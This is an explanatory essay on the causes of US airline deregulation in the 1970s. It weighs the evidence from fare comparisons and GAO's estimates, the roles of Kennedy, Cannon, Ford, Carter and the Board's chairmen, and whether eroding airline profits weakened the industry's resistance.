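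Direct comparison worked only where an intrastate airline flew, so in 1972 Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, calculated the fare that an efficient competitive airline would need on 30 busy routes that the Board's carriers served. He started from the trunks' own costs for 1967 to 1969, but assumed that airlines filled 60 per cent of their seats, spaced their seats about as closely as PSA did, used one of three efficient aircraft types depending on the distance, and earned a pre-tax return of 12 per cent on capital. The lowest ordinary daytime fares in the airline guide for early 1969 were between 20 and 95 per cent higher than the fares he calculated.

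Kennedy's subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check this work. GAO reproduced Keeler's results using his data and method. It then replaced parts of his cost model with the Board's own, allowed for discount tickets, kept a first-class cabin, and added quieter routes, using 48 city pairs to represent the national system. Its report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States* (1977), estimated that passengers had overpaid by $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year from 1969 to 1974, and that actual fares were 22 to 52 per cent above what less regulated airlines would have charged.

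Here too, the percentage depends on which total is used. In 1969 the trunk airlines took $5.4 billion from domestic passengers, and GAO thought $1.8 billion of that was unnecessary. The excess was a third of what passengers paid, or about half of the $3.6 billion they would otherwise have paid.

GAO also tested how much its answer depended on its assumptions, by changing them one at a time:

| Assumption | Overpayment per year, 1969–74 | Actual fares above estimated fares |
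|---|---|---|
| GAO's main case (60% of seats filled) | $1.4–1.8 billion | 22–52% |
| Planes only as full as they really were | $1.1–1.5 billion | 19–39% |
| 72% of seats filled, as on PSA in the early 1960s | $1.9–2.4 billion | 39–72% |
| No more seats per plane than the trunks had | $0.5–1.5 billion | 6–39% |
| Pre-tax return of 18% instead of 10.5% | $1.0–1.5 billion | 13–40% |

All of GAO's estimates show that passengers overpaid, but the lowest falls by almost two-thirds if it assumes the trunk airlines' roomier seating. Part of the estimated saving would therefore have come from giving passengers less space and, on some routes, fewer flights. GAO did not put a dollar value on that inconvenience. However, it thought the Board's cost model overstated the cost of short flights, and that a better model would have added between $325 million and $925 million a year to the savings. It asked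 readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude.

### Whether California was a fair comparison

At the 1977 forum, Albert Casey of American Airlines complained that critics gave his company no credit for its meals. He said intrastate planes flew 250 or 300 miles without serving food, while American had to feed people across the continent. But he put the cost of the food at about $4 a passenger, less than a fifth of the gap on Levine's route.

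Kennedy said that the low-fare airlines' pilots and mechanics belonged to the same national unions as those at other airlines and earned the same wages. The aircraft were mostly the same too. PSA put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 per cent of them, or about 95 passengers. American put 121 seats in the same aircraft and filled 55 per cent, or about 67 passengers. If the two flights cost the same to operate, PSA's cost per passenger was 30 per cent lower, before any saving on staff or ticket offices. Kennedy was promoting a bill, but these figures agree with what Jordan found for earlier years.

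California's mild weather may have helped its airlines a little, but it cannot explain why two fares existed for the same trip between Los Angeles and San Francisco. An airline that loses fewer flights to storms can fly each plane for more hours. Jordan found that the successful Californian carriers flew their aircraft about as many hours a day as the trunks did, even though their flights were shorter, which makes those hours harder to reach.

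A more serious objection was that the main Californian routes were very busy, which made it easier to fill planes. Jordan answered that the trunk airlines flew the same routes and filled a smaller share of their seats. When he compared timetables, he found that the intrastate airlines had matched their flights more closely to changes in demand. Routes between Northeastern cities were also busy, but passengers there paid about twice as much per mile as in California.

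That answers the objection for busy routes, but not for quiet ones. Edwin Colodny of Allegheny pointed out that the Board based fares on distance, not on how many people wanted to travel. He said many less-travelled routes would have higher fares without the Board's controls. The Californian figures could not disprove this, because the intrastate airlines most important to the comparison flew mainly between large cities. Keeler himself warned GAO that airlines might not be able to fill 60 per cent of their seats on routes with less traffic.

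Critics could also say that PSA was cheap because it was simple. Until 1965 it never served more than five airports at once, and it generally flew one type of aircraft. At the end of 1972, United served 89 cities with 388 aircraft. Jordan agreed that simplicity saved a great deal of money, but he argued that the Board had made the trunks complex by keeping specialists out, which obliged a handful of airlines to provide every kind of service. The economist George Eads raised a related problem with GAO's estimate. He argued that airlines try to make their whole network profitable, so they may sensibly run a half-empty flight if it adds to total profits. He thought Keeler's method was better suited to a few chosen routes than to a national total. GAO changed some of its assumptions in response but conceded that no available technique could model a whole network realistically.

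The airlines' most effective political argument was that profits from busy routes supported flights to small towns. Kennedy said his staff had asked which routes were paying for which, received no credible answer, and found no significant transfer in the airlines' books. He added that a third of the communities on the Board's system had lost service from the airlines it regulated in the previous fifteen years, and that unsubsidised commuter carriers had taken over in about two-thirds of those communities. Colodny replied that half of the 157 places dropped between 1962 and 1976 had produced fewer than five passengers a day. He meant that losing those services did little harm, but his figures also show that regulation had not preserved them.

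Levine gave the example of American Airlines, which had once claimed to lose money on all its routes between Boston, New York and Washington. It flew them many times a day and never asked the Board for permission to stop, so he concluded that they were profitable. If the public wanted flights for somewhere like Sidney, Montana, he said, the government could hire an airline to fly between there and Bismarck twice a day, which would cost less than restricting the whole market.

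Southwest's results in Texas were the best answer to the objection that California was unique. Keeler had left Texas out because Southwest had only just started. By early 1976, according to Levine, it was charging $25 from Dallas to San Antonio during the business day and $15 at night and at weekends. The Board's fare was $37, so Southwest was 32 per cent cheaper at busy times and 59 per cent cheaper at others, on a route that airlines regulated by the Board also flew. GAO used Southwest's experience in 1974 and 1975 to support the assumption that airlines could fill 60 per cent of their seats.

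Lamar Muse, Southwest's president, told the 1977 forum that low fares had greatly expanded the number of people flying. He was answering Casey's forecast that open competition would burn a billion extra gallons of fuel in its first year. Muse said no sensible airline would enter a route at the existing fare merely to divide the same passengers among more planes. He also claimed that Southwest saved fuel, because a seat on a typical 250-mile flight used six and a half gallons and a car used twenty. That comparison assumes that the driver would have travelled alone and that the plane was full.

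### The ten-year delay

By the mid-1970s the evidence on busy routes was strong, but it had been available for years, which is the main difficulty with treating it as decisive. The Board endorsed deregulation eleven years after Levine's first article, and Keyes had made her case sixteen years before Levine. GAO's estimate came out after the Board had changed its position, so it could have influenced only Congress.

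One of the Board's own lawyers had made similar calculations. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly from coast to coast for $79. Levine, who worked at the Board around that time, and an airline economist calculated that World would earn 30 to 40 per cent on its investment if it filled two-thirds to three-quarters of its seats. The Board put the application low on its list for hearings, then dismissed it under a rule that any application not heard within three years was moot. World later applied again at $89, when the ordinary fare was $174.

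Levine did not expect the research to prevail. His lecture, published in the spring of 1976, described an open market in air travel but said it was unlikely to happen, because airlines preferred struggling on to risking bankruptcy, aircraft makers sold more planes under the existing system, and regulators liked their jobs. Opponents of deregulation also chaired the important congressional committees. Consumers were the only group that stood to gain, but they had learned at school that regulation protected them from greedy businessmen. Levine predicted that the Board would become slightly tougher about fare increases and let a few companies expand, but in April it unanimously endorsed deregulation.

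So the scholar who knew the evidence best thought it would not prevail, and the interests he listed had not changed. *The Politics of Deregulation* (Derthick and Quirk, 1985), a study of airlines, trucking and telecommunications by two political scientists, opens with the same puzzle. Economists agreed almost unanimously that the controls on these industries were inefficient, yet hardly anyone expected the government to remove them. Derthick and Quirk argue that research usually has little effect when it first appears. When an urgent problem such as severe inflation arises later, officials have no time to commission new thinking, so they choose from ideas that are already worked out.

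The airline record fits this. Robson took the chairmanship partly because deregulation was already under discussion and needed no new money. Keyes was available to join Pulsifer's group and had been making her argument for a quarter of a century. The California comparison reached newspaper readers in October 1974, when Lewis Engman, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used it in the *Washington Post*, according to an article from FEE, a free-market foundation. That was nine years after Levine's article, in a year of high inflation and shortly before the congressional hearings that publicised the findings.

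But the Board had faced an urgent problem only a few years earlier, in the airlines' slump of the early 1970s. Levine's article and Jordan's book were already in print, yet Browne and Timm chose tighter controls, which were just as available. Worked-out ideas can include bad ones, and officials choose among them according to what they think the problem is. They protected the airlines when they were worried about the airlines' losses, and a study showing that the Board kept fares high became useful once their concern shifted to rising prices. Derthick and Quirk's account explains what reformers proposed better than it explains when they got their chance.

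The research may still have done something that inflation alone could not, because it let reformers argue that the Board's controls were what made tickets expensive. Without it, the natural response to high fares was the one Levine predicted, in which the Board refused more fare increases. Levine noted in 1981 that a defender of the self-interest theories might explain deregulation by saying that scholars had made it easier for voters to inform themselves. The simplicity of the fare comparison helped. Anyone could grasp that the same flight cost $22.50 or $44 depending on where the passenger bought the ticket, while Caves's analysis of industry structure was much harder for a voter or a senator to follow.

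The studies contained much less about what should happen to the Board itself. GAO called the arguments for competition "persuasive" but recommended only that the Board keep improving efficiency under its existing law and that Congress define what it wanted from air transport. Later that year, Casey told the forum that even the drafters of the reform bill expected the Board to need a larger staff and budget.

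## The case that Congress and two presidents were decisive

Economists had criticised the Board for a quarter of a century before leading politicians took up their case. Harry Truman, Dwight Eisenhower, John Kennedy and Richard Nixon all commissioned reviews of the regulatory agencies, and none went much further. Barry Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, argued that they stopped because no audience cared about reform, so they gained nothing by pursuing it. By the mid-1970s an audience had appeared. If he is right, the Board's chairmen and the scholars got their chance because President Ford, President Carter and a few senators had found that attacking high air fares was popular.

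### How a committee keeps a policy in place

Weingast starts with the committees of Congress, each of which controls proposals for new laws in one area, its jurisdiction. Members largely choose their own committees, and new members got one of their first three choices more than 80 per cent of the time. They ask for committees whose subjects matter to their supporters, so a few legislators, an agency and its interest groups deal with one another for years. Weingast calls this a "subgovernment". It is the same as the iron triangle, but he also explains why it lasts and what can break it.

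That account is meant to explain how policy can stay stable under majority voting. If legislators can vote on any pair of policies, a majority usually prefers some alternative to the current one. A majority may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that voting never settles on one of them. Yet Congress left airline regulation almost unchanged for forty years. Weingast argues that this was possible because the full chamber votes only on what the committee sends it.

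Let x be the present policy, W(x) the set of policies that a majority of the chamber would choose over x, and S(x) the set that the committee would choose over x. The committee will propose a change only if some policy is in both sets. If W(x) ∩ S(x) = ∅, the present policy survives, even when most legislators would vote to replace it. Weingast calls this a structure-induced equilibrium, because it depends on the rules about who may propose changes.

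Suppose airline competition runs from 0 (none) to 10 (completely open), present policy is at 2, and the legislator in the middle of the chamber wants 5. If everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal, a majority will vote for anything between 2 and 8. A committee whose members want 1 prefers only policies between 0 and 2 to the present one. The chamber would reject those, so the committee proposes nothing and policy stays at 2. If a committee whose members wanted 10 took over the subject, it would propose something just short of 8 and the chamber would pass it, so policy would move from 2 to almost 8 without any legislator changing their mind.

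The committee also controls the agency, and Weingast thinks it can do so almost invisibly. Its members can influence the agency's budget and staff, forbid spending on a particular programme, block appointments, and threaten an investigation. A Senate study of two other regulators, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission, found that sponsorship from Congress was the sole motive for nearly half of the appointments between 1949 and 1974. Officials who know this avoid upsetting the committee's supporters, and the members need only listen for complaints. Weingast therefore took the lack of hearings to mean that the committees were satisfied, whereas other scholars had taken it to mean that Congress was neglecting its agencies.

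That makes his claim hard to test, since a quiet committee looks the same whether it controls an agency or ignores it. Better evidence comes from cases where outsiders intruded on the committee's territory. When another committee tried to move the power to award airmail contracts from the Board to the postal service, Senator Howard Cannon, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, asserted his jurisdiction and forced the other committee to drop the idea.

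In Weingast's model, a policy remains stable as long as presidents take little interest in it, court precedents are settled, and public opinion and the balance of interest groups hold steady. He uses the telephone industry, which court rulings helped open to competition, to show how judges can disrupt a subgovernment. Courts play no part in his account of the airlines, where he thinks the other conditions stopped holding.

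Before 1974 the main airline issue in Congress was service to small towns. Towns complained loudly when they lost flights, but travelers did not complain about the lack of cheap fares, which they had never had. Members of the aviation subcommittee had good reason not to promote airline competition, since it might end some towns' flights and no one would thank them for it.

### Ford's bill

Ford disliked organised lobbies and found that audiences applauded when he attacked big government. Samuel writes that Ford told his staff to turn the theme into a policy. From the summer of 1974, a group of senior officials, most of them economists hostile to regulation, met at the White House twice a week to work out what to propose. On 8 October 1975 Ford sent Congress the Aviation Act, the second of three bills on transport. In his message he blamed high fares partly on inflation and fuel costs and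 partly on "long years of excessive economic regulation". He said that Congress had set out in 1938 to protect an infant industry, and that the airlines were no longer in their infancy.

The Department of Transportation described the bill's terms in *Aviation Act of 1975* (1976), a brochure promoting it. Airlines could cut fares by up to 20 per cent in the first year and 40 per cent in the second without the Board's interference. After that, the Board could reject a fare as too low only if the fare did not cover the flight's direct cost. Airlines could also raise fares by 10 per cent a year.

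New competition would arrive more slowly. From 1978 an airline could sell or lease a route to any other airline the Board found fit, and from 1981 each airline could add about 5 per cent a year to its route mileage. Small commuter airlines, which were exempt from the Board's control if their aircraft had no more than 30 seats, could keep the exemption with aircraft of up to 55 seats. The bill also set deadlines for the Board to decide cases and barred it from approving agreements between airlines to limit flights or fix fares.

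The airlines' trade association warned that many routes would lose service. The Department of Transportation replied that airlines were not required to fly most of the routes on the association's list, and that several airlines already competed on many of them. It counted fewer than half a dozen cities that relied entirely on unsubsidised scheduled airlines and might see service curtailed. This was a stronger answer than a general promise that competition would preserve service, though the department had written the bill.

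Ford's bill would have kept the Board, with authority to license airlines, approve fares and pay subsidies. The brochure raised the possibility of further deregulation after some experience with the new system. Even this limited bill attracted little enthusiasm in the Senate. According to the Heritage Foundation, two senators introduced it "by request", which allows a member to put forward a proposal without endorsing it.

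### Kennedy's hearings

Edward Kennedy took up airline reform because he chaired a subcommittee that had little to do. Stephen Breyer (2009), in *Interview with Stephen Breyer*, recalled that nobody had heard of the Subcommittee on Administrative Practice and Procedure. Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, suggested several subjects to Kennedy over dinner. Trucking reform would have saved consumers more, but the Teamsters' union would have fought it. Airlines were glamorous, and reform looked achievable. Kennedy had also noticed that Jimmy Carter, then governor of Georgia, was getting a good response by complaining about too much government. Samuel says Kennedy saw airline reform as an issue for a 1976 presidential campaign, but Kennedy did not run that year.

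The first hearings came about by accident, after Breyer learned in September 1974 that the Transportation Secretary was going straight from a White House meeting on inflation to one with airlines about keeping fares up. The department wanted airlines to charge more for cheap transatlantic charters. Critics thought it was protecting Pan American, which was close to bankruptcy. In October the Board ordered an increase. Kennedy held hearings in November, and Freddie Laker, the British owner of a charter airline, testified that the government was suffering from "PanAmania". The Justice Department then announced that the Ford administration opposed the Board's minimum charter fares, according to a chronology by Robert Martin in *Interviewer's Briefing Materials*. Kennedy argued that the Board was taxing the poor to subsidise the rich, because charter passengers were often poorer than people on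 scheduled flights.

The main hearings opened in February 1975. Breyer planned each day around a theme and prepared every question in advance. He wanted the first day's story to be that a Republican administration and a Democratic senator agreed, so the lead witness was John Barnum, then Acting Secretary of Transportation. Breyer remembers the story making the front page of the *New York Times*. The notes to *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (Schiller, 2020) list articles that suggest it ran on page 61.

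Consumer advocates, economists and officials criticised the Board, and Breyer recalls that only the airlines defended it. His staff had found many shocking anecdotes, such as a dog that came off a plane frozen, but he confined them to a single day of hearings. The other days dealt with how the Board set fares, awarded routes and enforced its rules. Kennedy learned the fare formula well enough to question witnesses on it without a script, and he repeatedly raised the gap between fares in California and those on the East Coast. When a woman protesting against school busing at a Boston session shouted that she had never been able to fly, Kennedy told her that was why he was holding the hearing.

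The most damaging material concerned Robert Timm, who had until recently been chairman. His Board had refused fare cuts that might keep the airlines from earning a 12 per cent return. During the hearings, the Board's enforcement chief killed himself, leaving a note that accused Timm of stopping inquiries into airlines' illegal political gifts. Schiller cites newspaper reports that two officials supported the accusation, though others at the Board disagreed about what had happened. Kennedy's subcommittee later referred Timm to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, and in December 1975 he resigned from the Board at Ford's request.

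A draft of the subcommittee's report reached the front page of the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975, under a headline saying that the Board had broken its own rules to help airlines. Schiller thinks Breyer almost certainly leaked it. Breyer remembers an office policy of keeping no secrets from anyone who asked. The final report, in early 1976, found that many of the Board's procedures fell short of "commonly accepted standards of fairness and openness". It recommended opening routes to new competitors and letting airlines compete on price.

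### Cannon changes sides

Kennedy could investigate the Board's procedures but could not send an airline bill to the Senate floor. Cannon's aviation subcommittee held that power, which under Weingast's model should have been enough to stop reform. Cannon also chaired the committee that approved spending on investigations, and he let Kennedy have the money that made the hearings possible. Breyer guesses that Cannon never read the memo explaining what the money was for.

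Weingast describes Cannon as a staunch opponent of deregulation at this stage, though Cannon's actions are easier to establish than his opinions. He opened hearings on Ford's bill in April 1976. In June he and Senator James Pearson introduced, again "by request", a limited reform bill drawn up by the Board, and in September he introduced one of his own. Early in 1977 he and Kennedy combined their proposals in one bill, S. 689.

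Weingast attributes the change to the threat to Cannon's jurisdiction. Kennedy had shown that the issue attracted favourable publicity, and he was becoming the Senate's spokesman on airlines. If he had won control of the subject, he could have proposed the most radical bill that a majority would accept. Cannon kept control of the subject and earned some of the credit by taking up reform himself.

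This is plausible, but Weingast himself says that one committee very rarely takes a subject from another, because Senate procedure is designed to prevent it. Cannon was therefore more likely to lose attention than jurisdiction. Robson's testimony also fits the timing equally well as a cause. By Weingast's account, Cannon was still denouncing decontrol in early 1976 and was advocating more competition by the middle of the year, and Robson testified in between. Weingast mentions Robson only briefly and says in a footnote that he took no bold initiative, which undervalues his part in the Board's conversion.

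Weingast also suggests, incorrectly, that Cannon's new cause helped him win re-election in November 1978. Cannon's seat came up in 1976 and not again until 1982, so he was not running when the bill passed, though he may still have cared what Nevada's voters thought.

### Carter and the coalition

Carter had supported airline reform in his campaign. In 1977 his administration worked through the senators' bill rather than sending Congress its own. His most important decision was to make Alfred Kahn chairman, with Kennedy's backing. According to Weingast, the committees that oversee an agency would normally have blocked a known critic of its regulations. Earlier presidents had seldom thought regulatory appointments worth fighting over, and committee members could usually reject a reformer without anyone noticing. By 1977 they would have had to reject Kahn publicly, against the wishes of both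 Carter and Kennedy.

Presidents could also pressure airlines because they had a say in which ones received overseas routes. Samuel reports that United seemed to do better in these awards after it broke ranks and endorsed deregulation. A spokesman for Western Airlines told him that Western's awards had "dried up" while it opposed the bill, "so we changed sides". One airline's explanation for its own reversal is weak evidence of a White House policy. But if it is accurate, politicians helped to change the industry's interests as well as responding to them.

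When Kennedy introduced his first bill in May 1976, his cosponsors included James Buckley, a member of New York's Conservative Party, and Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader. Conservatives wanted less government, and consumer advocates wanted lower fares and an end to favours for business, so both could support deregulation without agreeing about anything else.

Schiller, a legal historian, traces part of deregulation, usually counted as a victory for the free-market right, to the radical left of the 1960s. Writers such as the sociologist C. Wright Mills and the historian Gabriel Kolko had attacked the alliance between big business and the state, and Kolko argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation for their own protection. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and his colleagues applied similar ideas to one agency after another. Their 1973 book *The Monopoly Makers* had a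 chapter on the Board.

Schiller points out that Kahn's textbook and Breyer both cited Kolko and Nader. The citations show that the reformers had read this work, but they could have reached the same conclusion from the economics alone. Kolko and Nader's influence is easier to see in who supported reform than in what persuaded Kahn. Because people to his left were already attacking federal agencies, a Democratic senator could do the same without seeming to desert his party. Kennedy was not much of an ideologue, and Breyer says he liked the idea that Democrats were neither for nor against regulation in general and supported whatever worked.

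Inflation gave these groups a common and urgent complaint. A president who wanted to appear to be fighting rising prices could propose airline reform without asking for new spending, and Kennedy could embarrass an administration that held meetings about inflation while urging airlines to charge more. Some opponents attacked the inflation argument.

### The opponents and what they won

Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, the ranking member of the aviation subcommittee, set out the case against S. 689 to the pilots' union in May 1977. His Hawaiian colleague Spark Matsunaga put the speech into the Congressional Record in *Airline Reform* (1977). Inouye asked how deregulation would make Arab oil cheaper, lower the cost of borrowing or reduce the price of new aircraft. The bill as then drafted would have let airlines raise fares without the Board's approval by up to 10 per cent until the end of 1979 and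 up to 20 per cent after that. He expected airlines with little competition to raise fares at once. He also feared that a few strong carriers would drive out the rest and then charge monopoly prices.

He thought a promised subsidy might protect the smallest towns but worried more about medium-sized cities. Many of these cities had convenient one-stop flights only because the Board limited entry to busier routes. Once those routes opened, airlines would move their planes there. Eight trunk carriers had told the subcommittee that only a few of them could survive open competition, and other testimony predicted 50,000 to 70,000 layoffs. Because airline jobs depended heavily on seniority, a long-serving pilot who was laid off would struggle to find comparable work elsewhere.

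Inouye wanted to keep the existing system but have the Board decide route cases faster and let airlines vary fares within a fixed floor and ceiling. This was reasonable by 1977, because the Board was already allowing discounts under the old law. But his position, like Colodny's similar argument, depended on who ran the Board.

Matsunaga cited Hawaii, where Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines had been flying nearly empty planes between the islands, each trying to outdo the other, until the Board let them agree to cut their schedules. Without that agreement, he said, the state might have been left with a single airline. The reformers could have used the same example to support their view that airlines ran too many flights when they could not compete on price. But Ford's bill would have prohibited Matsunaga's remedy, an agreement between the only two local competitors.

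Opponents failed to stop deregulation but won substantial concessions on its terms. Weingast describes a 1976 Senate in which most members would accept less control over airlines but would not give up much support for small communities. He quotes a *National Journal* report that most senators asked only what the bill would do for their own state. In his model, a bill could pass only if it combined competition with protection for small communities.

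Cannon's full committee produced such a bill in October 1977, by 11 votes to 2. It cut the permitted fare increase to 5 per cent above a standard level. Airlines could choose a few routes each year to shield from automatic entry by competitors. Every place with air service was guaranteed at least two round trips a day, five days a week, until July 1988, with a subsidy where necessary. Workers with four years' experience who lost their jobs through an airline's bankruptcy or mass layoffs could receive compensation for three years and priority when other airlines hired. These labour provisions caused some of the fiercest disputes in the committee.

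The Senate passed its bill in April 1978 by 83 votes to 9, and the House passed its own in September by 363 to 8. Passage was harder than these margins suggest. Many members who voted yes would probably have rejected a bill without the subsidy, as Weingast's account of the Senate implies. Breyer had chosen airlines over trucking because he expected weaker opposition, which also helps explain the large majorities.

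### Who moved first

Some evidence suggests that politicians prompted the Board's change of policy. The Heritage Foundation says the Board set up its internal review in response to Kennedy's hearings. By Samuel's dates, Roy Pulsifer's group began work around December 1974, just after the hearings on charter fares but before the main ones. Timm may well have commissioned the review because Congress was already watching him. Ford had decided by early January 1975 not to reappoint Timm as chairman, so Kennedy's main hearings cannot have been the reason, though the Bahamas scandal and the charter hearings may have been.

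Robson's announcement still came before Congress had passed anything. No airline reform bill reached the floor of either chamber in 1976 or 1977. During that time, discount fares went on sale and Kahn began to loosen the Board's controls further. Weingast treats this as a "market test" for Congress, and concedes that without it Congress would have chosen a milder reform. By 1978 fares were down and airline profits were up, although a growing economy helped fill the planes.

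But the Senate voted before Kahn's most far-reaching changes. The Midway decision and the Board's wide fare zone both came in the summer, after 83 senators had supported a law that opened routes and loosened fares. The experiment with discounts, which had begun under Robson, did most to persuade them. When the House voted in September, it could also consider the summer's changes.

The two presidents had their greatest influence through their appointments. Ford replaced Timm with Robson, and Carter picked Kahn. Neither president's legislative proposals would have forced the Board to move as fast as it did. Robson had no plan when he arrived, however, so Ford can take credit for removing an obstacle and appointing an open-minded lawyer, but not for the policy that followed.

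The political explanation also accounts better for the end of the controls than for the end of the Board. Ford's bill kept the agency. The Senate committee's 1977 bill would have had it supervise subsidised flights until 1988. The clause that closed the Board came from Elliott Levitas, a congressman who wanted the bill to fail. Airlines for America, the trade association that once lobbied against reform, now gives Kennedy much of the credit for deregulation in *A Better Flight Plan*. His hearings made deregulation a national issue, but he aimed to change how the Board regulated airlines, and he did not need to abolish it to get cheaper fares.

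## The case that protection no longer paid the airlines

Most airlines told Congress that they could not do without the Board's controls, but the controls had not made them rich. Some economists think this is partly why the industry failed to stop reform. They argue that the profits the controls were supposed to secure had largely disappeared by the mid-1970s, and that firms do not fight very hard for rules that earn them little.

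### Where the money went

Because the Board set fares but not schedules, airlines competed by adding flights. The economists George Douglas and James Miller analysed the consequences in a 1974 book, whose argument Borenstein and Rose (2007) summarise in *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* An airline can win passengers by adding a flight, but it takes most of them from its rivals, who then add flights of their own. The airlines end up with roughly the same passengers spread across more planes.

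Suppose a flight on a 100-seat plane costs $5,000 to operate, however many people are on board. At $100 a ticket, the airline breaks even with 50 passengers, a load factor of 50 per cent. The Board then allows a fare of $125, so the same 50 passengers bring in $6,250 and the flight makes $1,250. The airlines add flights until each plane carries only 40 people. Forty tickets at $125 bring in $5,000, and the profit is zero again.

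Whether the whole profit disappears depends on how travellers respond to the extra flights. Suppose two airlines share 2,000 passengers a day and fly 20 times each. If passengers divide in proportion to flights, an airline that adds a twenty-first flight attracts about 24 more people and $3,000 in fares. That is less than the flight costs, so neither airline would add it. But several researchers found that the airline with most of the flights on a route won more than its proportional share of the passengers. If passengers divided according to the square of each airline's flights, for example, the extra flight would bring in about 49 people and $6,100. Both airlines would then keep adding flights until they had 25 each and neither made a profit.

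Load factors fell as the number of airlines on a route rose. Emptier planes gave passengers some convenience, but Douglas and Miller put a value on travellers' time and concluded that planes were emptier than passengers would have wanted on nearly all routes except short ones with a single airline.

The spiral of extra flights and higher fares that Levine described became known as the ratchet effect. By the early 1970s the average share of seats filled had fallen below 50 per cent for the first time under the Board. In a fare inquiry that ran from 1970 to 1974, the Board tried to stop the ratchet by calculating fares as if planes were 55 per cent full and airlines earned 12 per cent on their investment. An airline that flew emptier planes could no longer expect a fare increase to cover the cost.

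The airlines seldom earned that return. At the 1977 forum with Kennedy, Robson cited an article in American Airlines' in-flight magazine reporting that the industry had reached 12 per cent only once in twenty-five years. He added that from 1969 to about 1975 private investors had put money into only a few airlines. The economist Gary McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* (2015) uses a study by Elizabeth Bailey and two colleagues to show that the regulated airlines earned less than manufacturers in this period. The intrastate airlines earned more than the regulated ones while charging lower fares.

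### Remedies that drew attention

Under Browne, the Board had encouraged competing airlines to agree to cut their flights. In the example, if both airlines went back from 25 flights each to 20, they would together regain $50,000 a day. Their passengers would still pay $125 and would have ten fewer flights to choose from. A new airline could undermine such an agreement by replacing the flights that had been cut, so the Board's halt on new routes protected the agreements as well as the airlines.

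Airlines could also spend the extra money inside the plane. McDonnell quotes the economists Roger Noll and Bruce Owen, who describe an "almost comical" effort to stop this with rules on the size of a coach seat and the amount of meat in a sandwich. They also report that the Board denied consumer groups a formal role in its proceedings.

McDonnell argues that these measures showed the public whom the Board was protecting. This seems right, because a passenger cannot easily tell that a fare is too high, but anyone can understand an agreement to cancel flights. The measures also came at a bad time for the Board, because inflation and war had already lowered people's opinion of government.

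### Deregulation as a change in interests

Stigler's theory that firms obtain rules that bring them rents did not easily explain why Congress began to repeal such rules. In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) asked how well the theory had survived. The same reasoning about self-interest can explain repeal. Defending a rule takes money and effort, so firms that have already competed the rents away have less reason to defend it, and politicians lose less support by abandoning it. In Borenstein and Rose's summary, Peltzman saw changing economic interests as an important contributor to deregulation.

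McDonnell also links falling airline profits to Congress. As profits on busy routes shrank, airlines had less reason to keep supporting quiet ones. This threatened the towns that depended on those routes, and so could become a problem for the legislators who represented them. Like Weingast, McDonnell thinks Congress leaves an agency alone only while its decisions cause legislators no trouble.

This step requires busy routes to have paid for quiet ones on a large scale, and Kennedy's investigators found no significant transfer. At the forum, Albert Casey of American gave the example of passengers his airline carried from San Diego to Los Angeles for about $12, less than the full cost, because many of them went on to Chicago or New York. American was paying to fill its own long-distance flights, not to support a town that would otherwise have no service. McDonnell's argument does not depend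 wholly on this step, and he concludes that economists' ideas and interest-group politics together produced deregulation.

### What the airlines wanted

United endorsed deregulation in 1975. According to the Hoover Institution essay, United complained that the Board had given it almost no new routes in the previous eight years. The Board favoured weaker airlines in route cases and, according to Borenstein and Rose, tended to give unprofitable new routes to airlines that were doing well. United therefore had a grievance about how the Board shared out the gains from regulation, whether or not the industry as a whole was still gaining.

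Few others joined it at first. Levine wrote in March 1976 that hardly any aviation firms or lenders favoured Ford's bill, and that perhaps none favoured complete deregulation. A year later the industry was still divided. *Airlines fly different directions on deregulation* (1977), an article in the employee newsletter of Piedmont, a regional airline, quotes the Senate testimony of four trunk carriers' heads. The newsletter was not neutral, since the same page carried a cartoon about a worker who loses his job, pension and home to deregulation. The table combines that testimony with the positions taken at the forum and United's earlier endorsement.

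| Airline | Position | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United | For deregulation, from 1975 | The Board gave it almost no new routes |
| Southwest | For reform | Low fares had made money in Texas |
| American | Against the bill, but wanted Congress to settle the matter | Airlines needed stability to finance new aircraft |
| Eastern | For change, but against these bills | A few powerful airlines would survive, with old aircraft |
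| TWA | For delay, with fares free to move 15 per cent a year meanwhile | The industry was already highly competitive |
| Allegheny | For limited changes to the existing law | The richest airlines would crush the others |
| Western | For keeping the law | The public needed a dependable service |
| National | For keeping the law | The bill would not reduce the cost of fuel, labour or equipment |

Muse of Southwest was the only one of these executives whose airline the Board did not regulate. He told the forum that the way for an airline to make money was to lower fares, and that the Board and the airlines it regulated believed the opposite.

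The bill's opponents feared different things. When a questioner asked whether American could survive the bill, Casey said, "You can bet your life we will," and added that American would go after Allegheny first. Edwin Colodny of Allegheny took this as a joke but said it showed the problem. He wanted any new law to bar American, United, Northwest and Delta from adding route miles for at least five years. The regional airlines' trade association asked Congress to begin with the busiest routes, so that the trunk carriers could not move into smaller markets.

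Casey also complained that the debate itself was discouraging investors. He said five large insurance companies had once financed at least 85 per cent of US aircraft but would not invest while the rules were uncertain. American had raised money that spring from forty-three smaller insurers instead. He said the most important thing was for Congress to pass some legislation. An airline that wants the uncertainty to end can lose interest in defending the old system even if it would have preferred to keep it.

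### What protection still paid

Even when profits were poor, regulation could be worth defending for a weak airline because it worked as insurance. Levine pointed out that although earnings swung widely, the airlines' owners and lenders had faced little risk of losing their capital. The Board steered fares and routes to help weak airlines, and when that failed, a merger usually protected the investment. Lenders accepted the Board's certificates as part of the security for their loans. Levine expected open competition to make some inefficient airlines insolvent and their shareholders and unsecured lenders to lose money.

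Shareholders had a further reason to resist. According to a 1978 essay now on the Cato Institute's website, many of them had bought their shares long after the rules began, at prices that already reflected the protected profits. They might earn only an ordinary return on what they had paid and still lose money if the protection ended.

Airlines also insured one another against strikes through the Mutual Aid Pact of 1958, under which they compensated a member whose staff walked out. By 1970 every trunk carrier except Delta belonged. According to one study that Borenstein and Rose cite, the payments made some airlines more profitable during a strike than in normal operation. The 1978 Act ended the pact.

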